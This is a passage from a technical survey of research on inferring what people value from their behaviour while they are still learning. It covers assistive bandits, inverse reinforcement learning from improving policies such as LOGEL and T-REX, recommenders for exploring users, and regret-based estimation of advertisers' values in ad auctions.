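Chan and colleagues derived a general limit from the same idea. If the assistant is to pick the wrong arm with probability at most f, the learner's requests must carry at least

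(1 − f) × log₂N − 1

bits of information about which of the N arms is best. With four arms and a 10% chance of error, this comes to 0.8 bits, and with sixteen arms to 2.6. No assistant, however clever, can make up for requests that reveal less than this. The assistant's own behaviour matters too, because a learner can't reveal anything about arms they have never experienced.

Across twelve variants of the learners, those whose first five requests contained more information tended to have less regret with assistance (correlation −0.82). Less random versions of epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling were easier to help. The sample is small, and many of the variants were versions of these two strategies, but the result agrees with the theory.

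### When the assistant has the wrong model

Chan and colleagues then paired each trained assistant with every kind of person. The table shows the change in total reward over 50 rounds, compared with no assistance. Each column is labeled with the kind of person the assistant was trained to help.

| Actual person | Expert | Epsilon-greedy | Win-stay-lose-shift | Thompson | UCL | Gittins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
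| Expert | 1.46 | 0.24 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.28 | −3.09 |
| Epsilon-greedy | −3.95 | 2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | −1.97 | 0.94 | 3.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.21 |
| Thompson | −0.19 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −1.53 |
| UCL | 1.28 | 1.76 | −1.19 | 2.51 | 2.43 | 0.74 |
| Gittins | −1.50 | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 |

An assistant that modeled the learner as an expert made every learner worse off except the UCL learner. When the assistant used the right model of the learner, it helped every learner except the Gittins-index learner, which already performed close to the best possible level.

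Assuming a wrong model of learning usually did better than assuming an expert, but it did worse in four of the twenty cases. Three were the win-stay-lose-shift, Thompson-sampling and UCL learners when the assistant expected a Gittins-index learner, and the fourth was the UCL learner when it expected win-stay-lose-shift. Giles and Chan found that passive inference tolerated errors in one setting of a learning rule. The test in the table is harder because the assistant has the wrong kind of rule and its mistakes change what the learner experiences.

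The assistant trained on epsilon-greedy learners was the safest choice, because it helped all four learners who had room to improve. Four of the five assistants trained on learners also helped the expert. Someone who doesn't know whether a user is still learning risks less by assuming that the user is, provided the model of learning also works for people who learn in other ways. All these people were simulated, and Chan and colleagues call the strategies that real people use an important subject for further research.

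### Learners who dislike risk

Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, added a bias to the simulated learner, who gives losses more weight than gains and overestimates small probabilities, as in prospect theory, a psychological model of how people judge risks. The assistant can see which of three outcomes occurred, but not how much it was worth. It looks for values that, combined with the bias, would explain the learner's requests, and then chooses what someone with those values and no bias would choose.

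In a bandit task where the riskier arm was better, an unbiased learner earned an average of 100.4 over 300 rounds and the biased learner earned 82.0. Assistance raised the biased learner's average to 84.1, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.058). Where the safer arm was better, the biased learner's caution helped it, and the assistant reduced its earnings from 161.4 to 159.2. Koller and colleagues gave the assistant the exact strength of the bias, which no real assistant would have, so their results show that even a correct model of someone's bias is hard to turn into useful help.

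### An experiment with real learners

*Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) fits a learning rule to people's behaviour instead of choosing one in advance. In its model, a person has a current estimate of something, such as how a robot arm responds to commands, and acts nearly optimally given that estimate. A neural network predicts how the estimate changes after each step. The researchers trained the network to make people's observed actions as probable as possible, without data on the estimates themselves. The robot then plans its actions with the person's estimate as part of the state, so it can account for what each action will teach them.

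Participants steered a robot arm to four targets on a table by pointing a finger at a webcam, while software made the arm drift in one direction. Twelve people practised without help, and their data went into the learning model. Ten others then used the arm both with and without teaching from the robot, with the drift in a different direction each time. During teaching, the arm followed an equal blend of the person's command and the robot's. The robot exaggerated the drift at first, which led people to correct for it sooner. With teaching, people's own commands were significantly closer to the best ones than without it (p = 0.001). Yet they didn't report performing better or understanding the robot better, perhaps because the sessions lasted only a few minutes.

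This is good evidence that a learning model fitted to one group of people can be accurate enough to help another. But the participants already knew what they were trying to do, and were learning how the arm worked. The robot also had the correct answer, which an assistant for someone discovering their own tastes would not. Tian and colleagues studied changing goals and preferences only in simulation, where they assumed that the robot's choice was best and let it steer people towards that choice. They warn that if a person has a bias the model leaves out, such as short-sighted planning, the network will attribute its effects to learning, and the robot may influence the person in unintended ways.

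### Recommending to a learning user

A recommender system has less control than the assistant in a bandit, since it can only suggest. In *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, users reject suggestions that seem clearly worse than the alternatives and learn only from those they accept. The system can still find the best item, but to keep its chance of error at or below δ, it needs a number of interactions proportional to 1/δ. Cutting that chance from 10% to 1% therefore takes about ten times as many suggestions. If the system could see the rewards, the same reduction would take only about twice as many.

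Yao and colleagues studied recommendations from a very large catalogue. Each item has a list of features, and the user's taste gives each feature a weight. The system shows the user two items and records which one they pick. The user chooses based on their current estimate of the weights, which is accurate only for the kinds of item they have already tried.

The system tracks the region of weights that the user might have. If a viewer prefers a tense film to a funny one, the system can rule out weights that strongly favour humour. If the viewer knew their own taste perfectly, the system could cut the region in half with each choice. Because the viewer is still learning, it removes less than half, leaving a margin for error that depends on how much relevant experience the viewer has had. If the margin would be too wide, the system ignores the choice, suggests items with the features the viewer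 has experienced least, and tries again later. After a set number of rounds, it stops exploring and recommends the items it estimates are best. Yao and colleagues derived these stages mathematically, and Chan and colleagues' networks learned much the same ones through training.

They proved that the system's regret over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(1/2 + γ), where γ is close to 0 for a user who learns efficiently and approaches 1/2 for one whose estimates barely improve or who explores very erratically. With a hundred times as many rounds, the limit on average regret per round falls to a tenth when γ = 0 and to about a quarter when γ = 0.2, but it doesn't fall at all when γ = 1/2.

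In simulations, this method had lower regret than three standard algorithms for learning from comparisons. Two of them failed because they treated the user's errors as random noise. The third worked adequately when users started with broad experience, but did much worse when their experience had gaps. Yao and colleagues did not test the method on real users. The system also requires a rough limit on how badly the user learns.

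A shop can also encourage exploration with discounts, as in Liu and Ratliff (2024), *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents*. The simulated shopper picks the item whose average enjoyment so far plus discount is highest. Suppose a shopper's average is 0.7 for one brand of coffee and 0.5 for another. Any discount above 0.2 on the second brand makes them switch. The shop can't see the averages, but it can measure the difference between them by searching for the smallest discount that works. Each purchase then changes one of the averages, and the shop has to allow for that in later searches.

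Liu and Ratliff proved that the shop's regret, based on its earnings minus the discounts, grows roughly as √T with shoppers who never explore and as T^(2/3) with shoppers who sometimes do. An assistant could use the same technique to find out what a learner currently believes, but a seller can also use it to steer the learner towards whatever is most profitable.

### Teaching now or later

An assistant helping a learner has to decide how much to sacrifice now for better choices later. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) analyses this tradeoff for an algorithm that chooses which test results a doctor sees. In the paper's example, three tests have true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in predicting a disease. The doctor believes the weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15, and therefore badly overrates the most informative test.

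For a single patient, the algorithm should leave out the test the doctor misunderstands, because the doctor's average squared error is then 0.0925, compared with 0.2525 if they see all three results. But suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. If the algorithm always shows all three results, the error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero for every patient after that. If it always leaves out the misunderstood test, the error is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each one after that. By the third patient, leaving the test out has produced a total error of 0.2725, so showing all three results is better.

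Noti and colleagues proved that the algorithm can always do as well as possible by showing the same set of tests every time. That set is more informative the more weight the algorithm gives to the future and the faster the doctor learns. Most of their analysis assumes that the algorithm is given the true weights and the doctor's beliefs. An assistant helping someone discover their tastes must also weigh present benefit against future benefit, but without knowing what the person will turn out to like.

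### Assistants that talk to their users

A user may reject a good suggestion because they can't judge it. In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) model a user who is less likely to accept a change the further it is from what they have now, even if they would value the result. They proved that the proposals that reveal most about how much difficulty the user has with large changes are ones the user will probably reject. In one example, the most informative proposal has about a 17% chance of acceptance. Their simulated users don't learn, but the result also matters for users who do, because it shows that a helpful assistant shouldn't aim only for acceptance or treat every refusal as dislike.

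An assistant based on a language model can also ask questions, show examples and explain. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater and asked each one ten questions about features such as price, neckline and material. Participants could answer, ask to see examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant needed help with at least one feature. Participants stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% after an explanation.

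Saracay and colleagues then built a benchmark of simulated shoppers who start out aware of only a few of their preferences. Some of the others emerge in response to a question, while the rest require an example or an explanation. An assistant succeeds if the shopper chooses the right item from its five recommendations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received all the shopper's preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to help the shopper find them in conversation. None of the five models tested exceeded 56% in any product category. These models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

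The assistants were good at searching but poor at teaching. They asked many questions, including some that the shopper had already answered, and none explained technical features without being asked. When the researchers replaced one model's descriptions of example items with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Shoppers who knew all their preferences and had full descriptions of the recommended items chose better items than the assistants' top recommendations.

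The benchmark's shoppers have a fixed target and never change their minds, so it rewards an assistant for uncovering preferences that already exist. The study of real people can't show whether examples reveal existing preferences or create new ones, because it counted any preference that a participant wrote down after seeing an example. It also didn't test whether those preferences would last in use, since nobody had to wear the sweater.

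## Inferring reward from how a policy improves

An observer that can't question a learner or suggest anything can still compare the learner's behaviour before and after some practice. Several methods treat each change of policy as evidence about the reward that drove it. They assume that the learner is improving, and don't simulate what the learner believes after each experience, as Giles and Chan's observer does. The methods differ mainly in how they define improvement.

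In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) imagine Bob watching his Japanese friend Alice learn a board game from her grandfather. Neither friend knew the game before, and Bob doesn't speak Japanese, so he sees only that Alice's strategy improves until she can beat her grandfather. Bob could copy her latest moves and play about as well as she does, but if he can work out what she was trying to achieve, he may be able to beat them both.

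### The reward behind a single improvement

Jacq and colleagues assume that the learner maximises reward plus a bonus, weighted by 1/β, for keeping their choices varied. The learner has a policy π₁ and knows its Q-values, written Q₁, which include the bonus. They then move to a new policy:

π₂(a | s) = exp(βQ₁(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ₁(s, b))

This is the Boltzmann formula with the values of the old policy in place of Q\*. The learner favours whatever would be best now if they went back to their old habits afterwards. Taking logarithms gives

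(1/β) ln π₂(a | s) = Q₁(s, a) − c(s)

where c(s) is the same for every action in a state. The new policy therefore reveals the old policy's Q-values, apart from an unknown amount in each state. Shaping a reward changes Q-values in just this way, so the left-hand side is the Q-value of the old policy under some shaped version of the true reward. Call that version R̄. Q-values also satisfy

Q₁(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × average of [Q₁(s′, a′) − (1/β) ln π₁(a′ | s′)]

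where the average covers the possible next states s′ and the old policy's actions a′ in them. Replacing Q₁ with (1/β) ln π₂ and solving for the reward gives

R̄(s, a) = (1/β) × [ln π₂(a | s) + γ × average over s′ of D(s′)]

D(s′) = Σ π₁(b | s′) × ln[π₁(b | s′) / π₂(b | s′)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the learner's policy has changed in state s′. An action gets extra credit for leading to a state where the learner now behaves differently, because Q₁ gives that state's value under the old behaviour.

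Suppose a viewer can watch a film worth 2 to them and go to bed, or watch the first episode of a series. The episode is worth nothing in itself, but afterwards they can choose between the second episode, worth 3, and a quiz show, worth −1. Let β and γ both equal 1. At first the viewer makes every choice by tossing a coin. The first episode then leads to an average reward of 1 plus a variety bonus of 0.69, for a total of 1.69. This is less than the film's 2, so the improved policy favours the film.

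| Choice | True reward | Probability before | Probability after | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | 2 | 50% | 58% | −0.55 |
| First episode | 0 | 50% | 42% | 0.47 |
| Then second episode | 3 | 50% | 98% | −0.02 |
| Then quiz show | −1 | 50% | 2% | −4.02 |

The recovered rewards are very different from the true ones, but they rank whole evenings correctly. Two episodes total 0.45 and the film totals −0.55, and this difference of 1 matches the true rewards. The observer has identified the better evening while the viewer still usually picks the worse one. An observer who mistook the improved policy for an expert's would leave out D and rate the film about 0.3 higher than the two episodes.

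The formula requires the two policies, the discount factor and the next-state probabilities. An error in β does less harm, because it multiplies every recovered reward by the same number.

With Giles and Chan's learners, an observer could tell which shaped reward was the true one only while the learners' estimates were still inaccurate. Here the learner always has accurate values for their current policy, so two people whose rewards differ only by shaping improve in identical steps, and an observer cannot tell them apart. The observer learns no more about the reward from such a learner than from an expert with the same variety bonus, but learns it sooner. If the reward depends only on the state, the observer can separate it from the shaping and, in a deterministic environment, recover it up to a constant.

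### From exact policies to recorded behaviour

Jacq and colleagues first tested the formula in a gridworld with both policies known. A learner who moved at random scored −19.7, and one improvement raised the score to 0.72. An agent that trained on the recovered reward scored 5.68, the highest score possible.

Because an observer normally sees only actions, Jacq and colleagues fit a policy to each batch of behaviour and estimate how much each policy differs from the next. They then search for a single reward that explains all the changes, allowing a different shaping term for each change. The search starts from a reward that reproduces the learner's most recent behaviour.

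They tried this with four kinds of learner, giving the observer 1,000 actions per update and a β less than half the true one. The observer scored higher than the learner when the learner used the rule the observer assumed (4.68 against 4.18), a related rule called soft value iteration (4.73 against 3.59), or random steps towards the best policy (3.95 against 1.76). It scored slightly lower than a Q-learner (3.65 against 3.99), but the difference was well within the variation between runs. The method therefore still works when the observer is somewhat wrong about the learning rule, at least for algorithms that are heading towards the best policy.

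The next tests used robots simulated in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. On a scale where the learner's first observed policy scores 0 and its last scores 1, the observer scored between 1.40 and 1.54 on three of the four robots. On the fourth, a one-legged hopper, it scored −0.99, worse than the learner's first observed policy. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the hopper fell over so often early in training that the observer inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding.

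### Following the gradient

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, point out that people make mistakes as they learn and may get worse before they get better. Their method, LOGEL, assumes that the learner adjusts the policy's parameters θ along the gradient, the direction that raises total reward fastest. A step in this direction can still lower performance if it is too long and overshoots.

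LOGEL also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the type of square a person is standing on. The observer has to find the weights, w. It works as follows:

1. Fit a policy to each batch of behaviour, choosing the parameters that make the observed actions most probable. This is called behavioural cloning.
2. Subtract each set of parameters from the next to get the change, Δₜ.
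3. Use the recorded behaviour to estimate how a small change in each parameter would alter the total amount of each feature the learner collects. These estimates form a matrix, Gₜ.
4. Find the weights w and learning rates αₜ that best explain the changes.

If the assumptions hold exactly, each change is Δₜ = αₜGₜw. The last step therefore minimises the sum of the squared errors:

Σ ‖Δₜ − αₜGₜw‖², with every αₜ at least some small positive number ε

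The observer starts with a guess at the rates and alternates between two exact solutions, one for the weights given the rates and one for the rates given the weights:

w = (Σ αₜ²GₜᵀGₜ)⁻¹ × (Σ αₜGₜᵀΔₜ)

αₜ = the larger of ε and (Gₜw)ᵀΔₜ / ‖Gₜw‖²

Suppose a viewer values thrillers at 4, documentaries at 3 and comedies at 2, and starts by watching each a third of the time. With one parameter per genre and a learning rate of 0.3, one gradient step changes the shares to 36.7%, 33.2% and 30.1%. An observer who assumed a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 would conclude that a thriller is worth only 0.1 more than a documentary. An observer who knows the learning rate, and that the viewer has taken only one step, can work out that the difference is 1. If the learning rate is unknown, the observer learns only that the value of documentaries is halfway between those of the other two genres, since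 doubling every value and halving the learning rate would produce the same changes.

Ramponi and colleagues proved an upper limit on the error in the weights when the observer knows the policy parameters but has to estimate the gradients. Recording four times as many attempts from each policy halves the limit. Watching more updates reduces only part of it, because noise in the gradient estimates also introduces a bias that more updates don't remove. This makes people harder to learn from, since they may change after every attempt and so provide very little data on any one policy. In the gridworld, however, the bias made no visible difference.

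The gridworld had five areas with different rewards. LOGEL recovered the reward weights of all four learners that Ramponi and colleagues tried, including three that did not follow the gradient. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on the gradient learner and needed more updates than LOGEL for two of the others. In MuJoCo, LOGEL found a good reward for the hopper, where the earlier method had failed. It also found a good reward for a robot arm, though an agent using that reward learned more slowly.

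The setup of the hopper comparison gave LOGEL an advantage. Ramponi and colleagues gave it two features, how far the robot had moved and the size of its actions, so it only had to learn their weights, while the rival method had to learn a reward from scratch with a neural network. With those features, LOGEL could not have inferred a reward for lying on the ground. Someone studying a person's tastes may not know which features to provide.

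*Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (Krishnamurthy and Yin, 2020) uses noisy gradient estimates from several learners at once. Its algorithm generates parameter settings with probability proportional to exp(reward), so settings with higher reward appear more often. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) uses a similar approach to track a reward in real time. Both need access to numbers inside the learners, which no one can observe in a person.

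### Dropping the list of features

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* replaces LOGEL's weighted sum with a neural network, so the observer doesn't need a list of features. It also works from behaviour alone, without the learner's policy parameters. To get enough data to clone the learner's policy, it groups consecutive attempts into bundles and treats each bundle as if one policy produced it. A larger bundle provides more data but mixes policies that differ more. The method therefore needs the learner to change slowly, and it assumes the observer knows the learning rate.

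The test was a seven-by-seven grid with a goal in one corner. The observer saw 5,000 attempts in bundles of 15. An agent trained on the inferred reward earned 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for one trained on the true reward. The rough shape of the reward was visible after 750 attempts, long before the learner had finished. The observer's guess about the size of the learner's policy network sometimes affected the result. When the observer assumed a network twice as wide as the real one, the score fell to 46.9.

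A person would need a long time to produce this much data. At one film an evening, 750 attempts would take about two years, and 5,000 would take nearly fourteen.

### Assuming only that later is better

The method with the weakest assumptions about learning is T-REX, from Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. It needs a set of attempts ranked from worst to best, and it doesn't need to see the actions, only the states they led to. A neural network gives each state a reward, and training adjusts the network until better attempts have higher totals. For two attempts i and j, the model is

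P(j is better than i) = exp(total of j) / [exp(total of i) + exp(total of j)]

This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, applied to whole attempts instead of single actions. The ranking rules out a reward of zero everywhere and lets the observer extrapolate. If every improvement so far has involved moving faster, the network can give a high reward to speeds the learner never reached.

Someone usually has to supply the ranking, but Brown and colleagues also tried ranking a learner's attempts by when they happened. They used the worst attempts of simulated robots learning to move forward, and compared the results of this ranking with those of a correct one. The table shows the distance travelled.

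| Robot and attempts shown | Best attempt | T-REX, correct ranking | T-REX, ranked by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Hopper, worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
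| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

When the attempts were ranked by time, T-REX beat the best one it was given in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, it failed even with the correct ranking. This is good evidence that the order of attempts alone can reveal what a steadily improving learner is aiming at. A built-in penalty for wasted effort helped the robots, but it did not get them moving on its own.

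Ranking a learner's attempts from worse to better can't separate what the learner wants from whatever else changes with practice. Given correctly ranked attempts at the video game Pong, T-REX learned a reward that favoured long games that neither side won decisively, presumably because the better attempts had lasted longer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) proved that a ranking method of this kind can keep a fixed error even when the demonstrators' combined behaviour is arbitrarily close to optimal.

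Their alternative uses limits instead of a ranking. For each demonstrator, someone states a limit on how far that demonstrator's total reward falls short of the best possible, and the observer keeps every reward consistent with all the limits. An observer could treat each stage of one person's learning as a separate demonstrator, and the stages could then come in any order. But it would need to know roughly how well the person was doing at each stage, judged by a reward it has yet to infer.

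### Stalls, relapses and sudden insights

The methods make different demands on the learner and the observer:

| Method | What the learner must do | What the observer needs besides the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Jacq and colleagues | Respond to accurate Q-values for the old policy | Discount factor and weight of the variety bonus |
| Ramponi and colleagues (LOGEL) | Follow the gradient of true total reward | Features of the reward and the form of the policy |
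| *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* | Follow the gradient in small steps | Learning rate |
| Brown and colleagues (T-REX) | Earn more in later attempts | Order of the attempts |

People often stop improving before they reach their best. Suppose the viewer choosing between a film and a series stops after the first improvement. From then on D is zero, and the formula of Jacq and colleagues gives the same answer as for an expert, that the film is better. The longer the stall lasts, the more it outweighs the one informative change. LOGEL works better if it estimates the learning rates, because it can give a stalled period the lowest rate allowed, and that period then has almost no influence on the weights. A method that assumes a known rate can't do this, so its result implies that no small change would have made the learner better off.

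LOGEL can discount an occasional relapse in the same way. For T-REX, the damage depends on how many pairs of attempts end up in the wrong order. Brown and colleagues found that it tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs on the hopper. Suppose someone makes twenty attempts, improving for ten and then levelling off. About half of the 45 pairs among the last ten attempts will be in the wrong order, or 12% of all 190 pairs, and those attempts differ little in quality. But if the person does badly for five attempts, well for ten and badly again for five, at least 50 pairs will be in the wrong order, or 26%. These errors are also more serious than the ones in the test, which came from swapping neighbouring attempts.

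A sudden insight causes other problems. LOGEL can account for a large change with a high learning rate, but the gradient before the change may not point towards the policy the person ended up with. Bundling may combine attempts from before and after the insight into a policy the person never had. The approach of Jacq and colleagues suits sudden changes better, since a soft improvement can change a policy completely in one step.

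None of these methods deals well with a learner who draws the wrong lesson. If a viewer gives up on thrillers after one bad film, their policy has changed in a way that their true reward doesn't support. Jacq and colleagues' observer and LOGEL would both infer that thrillers really are worse, as would T-REX, because the later evenings contain fewer of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid specifying an update rule by assuming only that the learner's regret stays small or that their estimates converge, but this viewer would meet neither condition.

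### Evidence from people

Every experiment that recovered a reward from a learner's improvement used artificial learners. Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on human novices playing five Atari games, and it beat the best human attempt in three. But they ranked the attempts by score, so the result doesn't show whether people improve steadily enough for the order of their attempts in time to replace a ranking. *TROFI* (2025), a successor that needs rankings for only some of the recorded attempts, also takes those rankings as given.

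When time is unreliable, another person could supply the ranking. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), people watched robots learn two tasks, and their ratings of which robot was learning faster matched the robots' actual progress. Judging individual attempts seems harder. When Brown and colleagues asked online workers which of two game recordings was better, the majority answer was correct for 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best attempt in five of eight games.

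*Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations with Evolving Rewards* (Islam, Debnath and colleagues, 2026) studied 244 university students using a program that teaches probability. For ten of the problems, students chose whether to work alone, work with the program or read a worked solution. The method divides each student's record into stretches, lets the reward differ between stretches, and gives more weight to decisions that score higher on a measure of quality. It predicted the choices of students in a later semester better than seven existing methods did.

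This suggests that imperfect human behaviour contains useful information once an observer has some measure of its quality. It doesn't show that the inferred rewards are correct, because nobody knows what the students valued. Because the method lets the reward change over time, it can also infer a new goal when a student may only have found a better way to reach an old one.

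## Assuming only that regret becomes small

The methods so far require the observer to know how the learner learns, or at least that later attempts are better than earlier ones. Economists who study online auctions assume only that, over many auctions, a bidder earns nearly as much as they would have by repeating the best single bid, so their average regret is small. A bidder can achieve this in many ways, and the observer doesn't have to know which.

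The assumption that regret becomes small is fairly mild. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) treats it as a lower bound on rationality, since a bidder who always made the best choice would also meet it. A bidder can also meet it by following a simple procedure, such as choosing each option with a probability that grows with what that option would have earned so far. With ten options and 1,500 rounds, a well-tuned version of this procedure has an expected regret per round of at most about 8% of the largest possible payoff, whatever the other bidders do.

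### The values that fit a history of bids

In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) developed the approach for search advertising, where advertisers bid an amount per click for a place beside the search results. The learner is the advertiser, and the unknown value v is what one click is worth to them. The company running the search engine knows the bids, clicks and costs, and can calculate what any other bid would have brought, but it doesn't know v.

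Let U(b, v) be the profit from bidding b, which is v times the expected number of clicks, minus the expected cost. An advertiser with value v who bid b₁, b₂, …, b_T has an average regret of at most ε if

(1/T) × Σ U(bₜ, v) ≥ (1/T) × Σ U(b′, v) − ε, for every fixed bid b′

Both sums use the bids that rivals actually made. The rationalizable set contains every pair (v, ε) that satisfies this condition. If ΔP(b′) is the average number of extra clicks from switching to b′, and ΔC(b′) is the extra cost, the condition becomes

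v × ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε

For example, an advertiser's bids might bring 10 clicks an hour for 20 coins. A steady lower bid would have brought 6 clicks for 8 coins, and a steady higher bid 14 clicks for 44 coins. If the advertiser has no regret, the four clicks they would lose by bidding lower must be worth at least the 12 coins saved, so a click is worth at least 3 coins. The four clicks they would gain by bidding higher must be worth at most the extra 24 coins, so a click is worth at most 6. If the observer allows a regret of up to 4 coins an hour, the range widens to between 2 and 7.

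Another advertiser also gets 10 clicks an hour, but by switching between the lower bid and the higher one, at an average cost of 26 coins. A steady bid in between would have brought the same clicks for 20. Whatever a click is worth to this advertiser, they have lost at least 6 coins an hour, so no value fits their bids with ε below 6. At ε = 6, every value from 3 to 6 fits. The observer can tell that this advertiser is experimenting or making mistakes, even without knowing how much they value a click.

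Each alternative bid puts one linear constraint on v and ε, so the set is convex, and at any given ε the values that fit form a single interval. Nekipelov and colleagues don't make the common economic assumption that advertisers have correct beliefs about their rivals, but they do assume that advertisers understand the rules and that v stays the same throughout. The weaker assumption about behaviour requires little extra data. The search engine's estimate of the set from a sample of auctions improves almost as fast with sample size as estimates that assume every advertiser has already found the best response to the others.

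An observer who wants a single number can take the value with the smallest regret, known as the minimum-regret estimate. This is the value that makes the learner's choices look as good as possible. If someone makes a mistake that would have been sensible under different values, the estimate moves towards those values.

### Microsoft's advertisers

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They chose nine accounts in one industry whose bids changed often, up to several times an hour, and so were probably set by software. Each account had many listings, each an advertisement paired with a search term. For each listing, they found the value that minimized regret as a share of the best achievable profit.

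On this estimate, advertisers typically bid around 60% of what a click was worth to them. About 30% of the listings in an account had almost no regret. In the rest, regret was spread fairly evenly between zero and 40% of the best achievable profit, which Nekipelov and colleagues took as a sign that the software was still learning how to bid on them. Listings with more regret tended to have bids further below the estimated value, but the correlation was small.

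Nobody outside the companies knew what a click was worth to them, so these results can't show whether the estimates were right. There is some reason to think they were too high. Jalaly, Nekipelov and Tardos (2017), in *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets*, point out that measuring regret as a share of profit favours larger values, because a larger value makes the same loss a smaller share of profit. If the estimates were too high, the advertisers were bidding more than 60% of their true values.

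### An experiment with assigned values

Nisan and Noti (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested the method on 120 people whose values they had assigned and therefore knew. The participants played in 24 sessions of five players each. Each session lasted 25 minutes and ran one auction per second, for a total of 1,500 auctions per session. The five players had values of 21, 27, 33, 39 and 45 coins per click, and competed for five positions with click rates between 2% and 38%. They could change their bids at any time, and those who finished with more coins received more money. The researchers told players their values in half of the sessions, while players in the other half had to work out their values from what they earned.

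The sessions used two auction rules that both give better positions to higher bidders but set different prices. Under the generalized second-price rule (GSP), which search engines commonly use, a bidder pays the next-highest bid for each click. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule (VCG), a bidder pays for the clicks that lower bidders lose because of them, valued at what those bidders say a click is worth.

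Suppose a player values a click at 45 coins and faces rival bids of 40 and 10 for three positions that attract clicks 38%, 29% and 20% of the time. Under GSP, a bid of 45 wins the top position at 40 coins a click, for an average profit of 1.9 coins per auction. A bid of 30 wins the second position at 10 coins a click, for an average profit of 10.15. Bidding below one's value can therefore earn much more than bidding it. Under VCG, the bid of 45 earns 12.6 and the bid of 30 earns 12.15. Bidding one's true value under VCG is never worse than any other bid, whatever the rivals do.

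Under both rules, players changed their bids more often as the session went on, even under VCG when they knew their own values. Their regret still fell, most quickly at the start, and was around 15% of the best achievable profit towards the end. None of the 60 people in the GSP sessions did better than the best fixed bid.

Regret depended heavily on the value a player received. In the second half of the session, players with the highest value lost less than 6% of the profit they could have made with the best fixed bid, while players with the lowest value lost more than 50%. The gap was smaller in coins, because players with low values had less to gain. Their best strategy was to accept a poor position, but many kept bidding too much. Nisan and Noti suggest that these players found losing frustrating and kept trying to win. The researchers assigned the values at random, so the gap can't be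 due to less capable people having lower values.

This gives another possible explanation for the Bing results. A listing with high regret may belong to someone who is still learning, or to someone who has a low value and keeps overbidding.

### How accurate the minimum-regret estimates were

Nisan and Noti then hid the assigned values and estimated them from the bids in the second half of each session. They measured error as a percentage of the true value, using a root-mean-square average, which gives extra weight to large misses. Under VCG, the minimum-regret estimate had an error of 23.37%. Taking each player's average bid as their value, which would be correct if everyone bid truthfully, gave an error of 23.38%.

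GSP is harder for traditional methods because it has many possible equilibria, which are combinations of bids where nobody gains by changing their own. The minimum-regret estimate had an error of 25.51%, compared with 28.94% for a method that treated each player's average bid as the best response to the others' bids. A third method, which assumed the particular equilibrium in which everyone pays VCG prices, had an error of 30.60%. Only 13.3% of the auctions fitted that equilibrium with no adjustment to the bids. The minimum-regret estimate's error was statistically significantly lower than the third method's, but not the second's.

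So the weaker assumption did at least as well as the stronger ones, and the same procedure worked for both auctions. The procedure still made large errors for people with low values. In the GSP sessions, it overestimated the lowest value by 37% on average, so it put the value of a click at about 29 coins for a player who valued it at 21. Dividing those estimates by 1.37 made them more accurate, but Nisan and Noti got that number from the true values, which an observer wouldn't normally have.

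Overbidding may be less common outside the laboratory. Jalaly and colleagues studied estate agents who bid for advertising space on Zillow, an American property website. They note that frustrated agents could leave, and many did, while the participants in the experiment were paid to stay. But the agents' bids raised another problem, because most agents had small budgets, and an agent who has spent their budget can't bid more even if they would value more advertising.

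Jalaly and colleagues also used minimum regret to study the many agents who ignored the bids Zillow recommended to them. For each of these agents, the researchers assumed the value that made the agent's own bidding look best. Even so, about half of the agents would have had less regret if they had followed the recommendation. An observer can therefore identify mistakes this way without knowing someone's exact value.

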